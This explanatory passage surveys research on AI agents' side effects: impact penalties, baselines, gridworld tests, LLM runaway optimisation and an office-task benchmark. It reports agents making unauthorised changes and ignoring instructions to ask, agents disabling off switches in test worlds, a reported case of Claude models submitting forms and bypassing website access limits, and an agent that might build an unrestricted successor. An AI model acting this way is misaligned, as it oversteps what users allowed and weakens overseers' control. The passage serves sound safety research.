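The Act would probably not classify an energy-saving cooling controller as high-risk. It lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but these are parts that protect the infrastructure, such as the fire alarm controls of a cloud computing centre. The Act might therefore cover a monitor that keeps servers from overheating but not the learning controller it supervises.

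European aviation has the strictest rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes learning during operation. Airlines and manufacturers can collect data in service and train a new version on the ground, but that version must be approved as a design change before it flies, so daily retraining would be impractical in an aircraft. The agency's November 2025 proposal for formal AI specifications builds on the 2024 guidance.

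## Penalising side effects in AI agents

Even in Google's cooling trials, the managers had never listed every situation they would find unacceptable. An AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions to complete a task, may work in a kitchen, in an office or on the open web, where nobody could list every variable worth protecting. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares gaps in an AI system's objective to gaps in contracts between people, and argues that the gaps in the objective are fundamental and not just the result of poor engineering. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to penalise side effects without listing each one.

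### What an incomplete objective costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete objective eventually does more harm than good. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so the agent can raise some attributes only by lowering others.

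One example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. To represent limited attention and screen space, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, the total value is 16. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four values are 5. But the agent continues until revenue and engagement are each 7.1 and the others are zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start, even though the agent's score rose throughout.

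The loss stops there because an attribute at zero uses no resources, so lowering it further would free nothing. The main theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. It also requires, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under these conditions, pursuing any incomplete objective eventually lowers people's well-being below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

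The theorem's most questionable assumptions in practice are that the objective never changes and that the agent pursues it forever. Real tasks finish, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long an agent can work before the total starts to fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, each gain in its objective is a real gain, but they acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. Alternatively, people can keep updating the objective to include whatever matters most at the moment. In the model, this guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. The condition about speed is similar to Wiener's worry about slow human supervision.

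### A price on changing the world

An impact penalty is a practical approximation to holding everything else constant. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state chosen for comparison, the deviation measures how much the current state differs from it, and λ determines how heavily that difference is penalised.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why a penalty can work better than a ban. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and both breakages are irreversible. Suppose each counts as a deviation of 10, the detour loses 1 unit of reward and the omelette is worth 50. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the agent spares the vase and still breaks the eggs, as it would with any λ between 0.1 and 5.

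A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Its flaw is that the penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure relative reachability, which counts how many options the agent has destroyed. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state y, and let

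R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Then

deviation = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaces the states with other goals the agent might have had. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

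penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, do nothing)

where R is the task reward. The idea is that a robot that breaks a factory machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine, probably including the goals its designers forgot to specify. The other goals can therefore be random.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

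### Three baselines in a world with three states

A penalty with a badly chosen baseline can cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with conveyor belts in small grid worlds. In a simplified version, a single object is on the belt, on a table or gone. At each step the agent can lift the object onto the table, put it back on the belt or wait. If the agent waits while the object is on the belt, the object will be gone at the next step. While the object is on the belt or the table, the agent can still bring about all three states, but once the object is gone, the agent cannot bring it back.

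Let the deviation be the share of states whose reachability differs from the baseline. It is 0 between belt and table, and 2/3 between either of them and "gone". With λ = 0.3, a deviation of 2/3 costs 0.2 per step. The agent has ten steps and one of two jobs:

- The object is a plate of sushi, which a customer takes at the end of the belt. The agent earns 1 for an unrelated task that it can do whether or not it touches the plate.
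- The object is a vase, which breaks at the end of the belt. The agent earns 1 for lifting it off.

The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had waited instead of taking its latest action. The table gives the agent's total reward.

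| Baseline | Leave the sushi | Take the sushi | Keep the vase safe | Put the vase back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Inaction | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Stepwise inaction | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent loses 0.2 for every step after the customer has eaten the sushi, so it scores higher by taking the sushi from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With the inaction baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone but destroys the vase. It earns its reward by rescuing the vase from the belt, but the vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation and is penalised at every step. The agent then puts the vase back on the belt to stop the penalties, which is called offsetting.

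Only the stepwise baseline gives the right behaviour in both jobs, because the agent is penalised once for each change. But it works here only if the penalty includes later effects. When the agent puts the vase back, it has lost no options yet, since it could still lift the vase off again. The table therefore compares outcomes after one more step of waiting, when the vase breaks in one case and not in the other. Without that comparison, returning the vase to the belt carries no penalty and both vase plans score 0.8.

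Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent stops steering. If the penalty is measured against that crash, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

### Tests in grid worlds and SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in grid worlds, including one from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test problems published in 2017. Each world has a performance score that includes safety and is hidden from the agent. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Badly designed penalties led to worse results than this. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline reduced the sushi score to 0, and its discounted form with the inaction baseline reduced the vase score to 0.

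AI Safety Gridworlds includes a world where the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to perfect in this world with every baseline. The simple measure of whether the agent can return to the baseline state scored 0, because pushing the box in any direction incurred the maximum penalty.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each world, the researchers tried eight values of λ and kept the one with the best performance score. That score counts side effects that a real designer would not know about.

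Turner and colleagues used five worlds, which also tested whether the agent would bump into a person or disable its off switch. Without a penalty, the agent failed three. AUP with look-ahead passed all five, while relative reachability in its original form failed two. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would also pass if it used AUP's baseline and way of counting gains, so the results are stronger evidence about those two choices than about which idea is better. In the box world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

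A grid of a few dozen squares is a very easy test. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder one, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A careless change can spread and destroy patterns far away. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with just one random goal. The agent completed the tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. It is surprising that one random goal worked at all, and it may not work in an office, where most of what matters to people leaves little trace in the data an agent sees.

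Progress is also hard to measure. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that a measure of side effects that fits many settings is hard even to define, whereas failure is clearly defined for a robot avoiding obstacles.

### Learning the penalty from people

People can often recognise a side effect they would never have thought to list. In one approach, which Saisubramanian and colleagues have developed, the agent learns from human feedback how harmful its actions are. It then looks for the least harmful way to do its task within an allowed loss of performance, δ:

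minimise learned harm(π), subject to task cost(π) ≤ (1 + δ) × lowest possible cost

For the self-driving car that soaks pedestrians, suppose the fastest trip takes 600 seconds, slowing down for puddles adds 12 seconds, and a detour around the wet street adds 60. If δ is 5%, the car may take up to 630 seconds, so it slows down but does not take the detour. The designer has to choose δ, but a permitted delay of 5% is much easier to judge than a value for λ.

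Constrained reinforcement learning, which some cooling controllers use, limits harm and maximises reward. Here the limit is on the loss of performance, so the agent accepts any amount of harm that it can't avoid within 630 seconds. A designer who considers some harms intolerable still needs a separate limit on those.

The other weakness is the reliance on human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues doubt how well an agent can learn a general habit of avoiding side effects from human oversight, and expect this to depend on how varied the situations were in which it received feedback. For example, an agent that people have corrected only about puddles may learn nothing about gravel. They also describe a method by Zhang and colleagues in which the agent can freely change some features of the world and asks a supervisor about the others. This method helps only if someone has already divided the world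 into suitable features.

### Objections to impact penalties

One criticism is that the method depends on a good choice of λ, the weight on the penalty. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, and with it the agent's ability to pursue any other goal, so the penalty before weighting equalled the sum it is divided by. The agent therefore received 1 − λ for success, which is negative when λ is above 1. When λ was too small, side effects returned. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

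A suitable penalty weight λ may not exist. Suppose an omelette is worth 3 units and breaking the eggs counts as a deviation of 10. The agent cooks only if λ is below 0.3. If scratching the pan saves time worth 1 unit and counts as a deviation of 3, the agent avoids scratching it only if λ is above 0.33. No value of λ makes the agent both cook the omelette and protect the pan. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that adjusts λ automatically during use, raising it after violations and lowering it when there are none. This suits harms that someone will notice and that are small enough to learn from.

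The penalty also depends on how the agent represents the world. If its description of a room omits the vase, the agent can break the vase without penalty. Even a complete description can give odd results. If a room has ten vases that the agent can break, there are 1,024 possible combinations of intact and broken vases, and each breakage halves the number the agent can still reach. Relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.999 for breaking all ten. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for breaking the last of the ten is only 0.001.

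AUP can avoid this by adding one goal per vase, which makes the penalty for each breakage about the same. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving more weight to the states people care about and learning the weights from feedback. Both repairs are reasonable, but they bring back part of the list that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Harm can also build up in small steps. With the stepwise baseline, each change becomes part of the next baseline, so nothing limits the total. If every step brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.2, the agent gains by taking a thousand steps. MCAS had the same weakness until Boeing limited its total movement. A similar cap could limit an agent's total deviation from the starting state, but it would also count changes that other people make, and the agent might again take the customer's sushi to stay below the cap.

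### Language models that have to hold a quantity steady

Most AI agents in use in 2026 are large language models with access to tools, and their objective is an instruction in ordinary language. Many people assumed that such models would be less prone to runaway maximisation than agents trained by reinforcement learning. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this assumption with simple simulations in which a model has to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, keep one or more quantities near a target, or balance several goals with diminishing returns.

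None of these tasks rewards maximising a single number. If a quantity should stay at a target, too much is as bad as too little. With diminishing returns, an agent does better by dividing its effort between goals. For example, if each of two goals is worth the square root of the units the agent puts into it, dividing 16 units equally yields a total of 5.7, while putting them all into one goal yields 4.

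The models clearly understood the objectives and often behaved well for many steps before they began to ignore targets, maximise quantities without limit or pursue one goal at the expense of the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that these failures consistently resembled runaway optimisation rather than mere incoherence. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably but did not prevent every failure. One hypothesis is that a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the original instruction.

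The simulations are very simple, and newer models may do better. But their simplicity makes the failures more striking, since a thermostat can hold one quantity steady. An engineer who needs a steady temperature should, at most, let the language model choose the target and use a conventional controller to hold it.

### Unauthorised changes in office tasks and on real websites

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in office work. The researchers gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and wrote down in advance which changes the user had authorised in each. They counted any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, as a side effect. It is often possible to list every change an agent may make in a short task, even though nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

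The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. In half of the runs with such changes, the effects reached someone outside the organisation. Success was a poor guide to safety. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, about 88%, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs respectively. (These models are no longer the newest.)

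More than half of the problem runs involved ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails have that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs. On the remaining tasks, the rate was 8.4%. Typical errors were cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one, or replying to a customer and also commenting on an internal ticket.

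The study's headline figure, that 12.8% of successful runs had side effects, is misleading because it includes ambiguous tasks, which have no goal to check and so count every run as successful. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1%. The study also measures whether changes were permitted rather than whether they were harmful, and some of the extra changes may have been welcome. Still, three independent reviewers agreed with the official verdict on 72 of the 78 changes for which they reached a clear majority.

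In a smaller test with three models, a rule requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. Asking the models to write a preview of each change lowered the completion rate less, but clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one of them. Choosing λ involves a similar trade-off, though here the designer can measure both the unauthorised changes and the completion rate.

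Similar problems have occurred outside simulations. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. The models had submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on access to some public data, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that this happened in tests and internal use, and that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

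An impact penalty might have discouraged the agent from submitting the forms, if it could predict their effects. The penalty would have done little to stop the agent from bypassing the restrictions, because reading data changes almost nothing on the website. A list of permitted actions can cover both cases. Telling a model about the risks may not be enough, since *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) warns that agents do not always act on what they know.

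### Golden Handcuffs: a proof about avoiding the new

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that needs neither a baseline nor a list, because it avoids anything unprecedented. It works as follows:

1. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is a large number.
2. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose.
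3. If the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or less, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, chooses the next action.
4. A mentor also takes over at random times, so that the agent can learn good strategies. The chance of this is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·p. This bound equals −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

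Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at nearly every step. They also prove a safety result. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise some event. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent never causes the event, while acting on its own plan, before a mentor has caused it. Nobody has to name the event in advance. But each additional bit in its description doubles the L required, so the guarantee is weakest for harms that are complicated to describe, and a larger L makes the agent more timid.

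The proofs assume that the mentors are safe, that the agent's beliefs include the true environment and that the real rewards are never negative. The agent considers every environment a computer could simulate, so no computer can run it exactly. It also can't tell good novelty from bad. With a large enough L, an office agent would let a mentor handle its first invoice, and it could not achieve a simply described result that none of its mentors could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs.

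The result is best read as an argument for a design principle that engineers already use in a rough form. Google's cooling program, for example, penalised actions for which its networks' predictions differed. Such differences are a much weaker signal of novelty than the one in the proof, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same error.

### Which engineering defences carry over

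Engineers can apply some of the older defences to an AI agent almost unchanged. The others need a model of how the controlled process responds, and no such model exists for an office, a market or the web.

| Defence | What it requires | Can engineers use it for an agent in an open environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on commands | A list of permitted actions | Yes |
| Analysis of unsafe commands (STPA) | A list of commands and circumstances | Yes, though the list of circumstances will be incomplete |
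| Human approval | Time to wait for an answer | Yes, for most office work |
| A restricted area of operation | A boundary the agent cannot cross | Yes, if the boundary holds |
| Gain and phase margins | How strongly and how quickly the process responds | No |
| Safe sets and predictive filters | A forecast of what each action leads to | Only for parts with known rules, such as a database |
| Proof that the whole loop is safe | Equations for everything the agent affects | No |

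Limits on commands carry over best to AI agents because they require no predictions. Ordinary code can stop an agent from deleting files, spending more than a set amount or writing to strangers, just as it limited the settings in Google's cooling program. Anthropic's decision to cut web access resembles the approach of ALAADy, a study of cargo drones restricted to flying over unpopulated land.

Fallbacks transfer less well to AI agents. Unlike an aircraft, an agent can usually pause without doing much harm. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave two incomplete copies, so its designers need a way to undo unfinished work. Backups and delays in sending emails also provide a safety margin by giving people time to reverse a mistake before it does damage.

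Impact penalties are among the defences that need a model of the environment. To calculate relative reachability, an agent must know which states it could still reach, and to use the stepwise baseline, it must predict what would happen if it did nothing. An agent using AUP can instead learn the values it needs by trial and error, but it then needs somewhere safe to practise.

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that the code around an agent never lets it email anyone outside the company, but not that the emails it does send are harmless.
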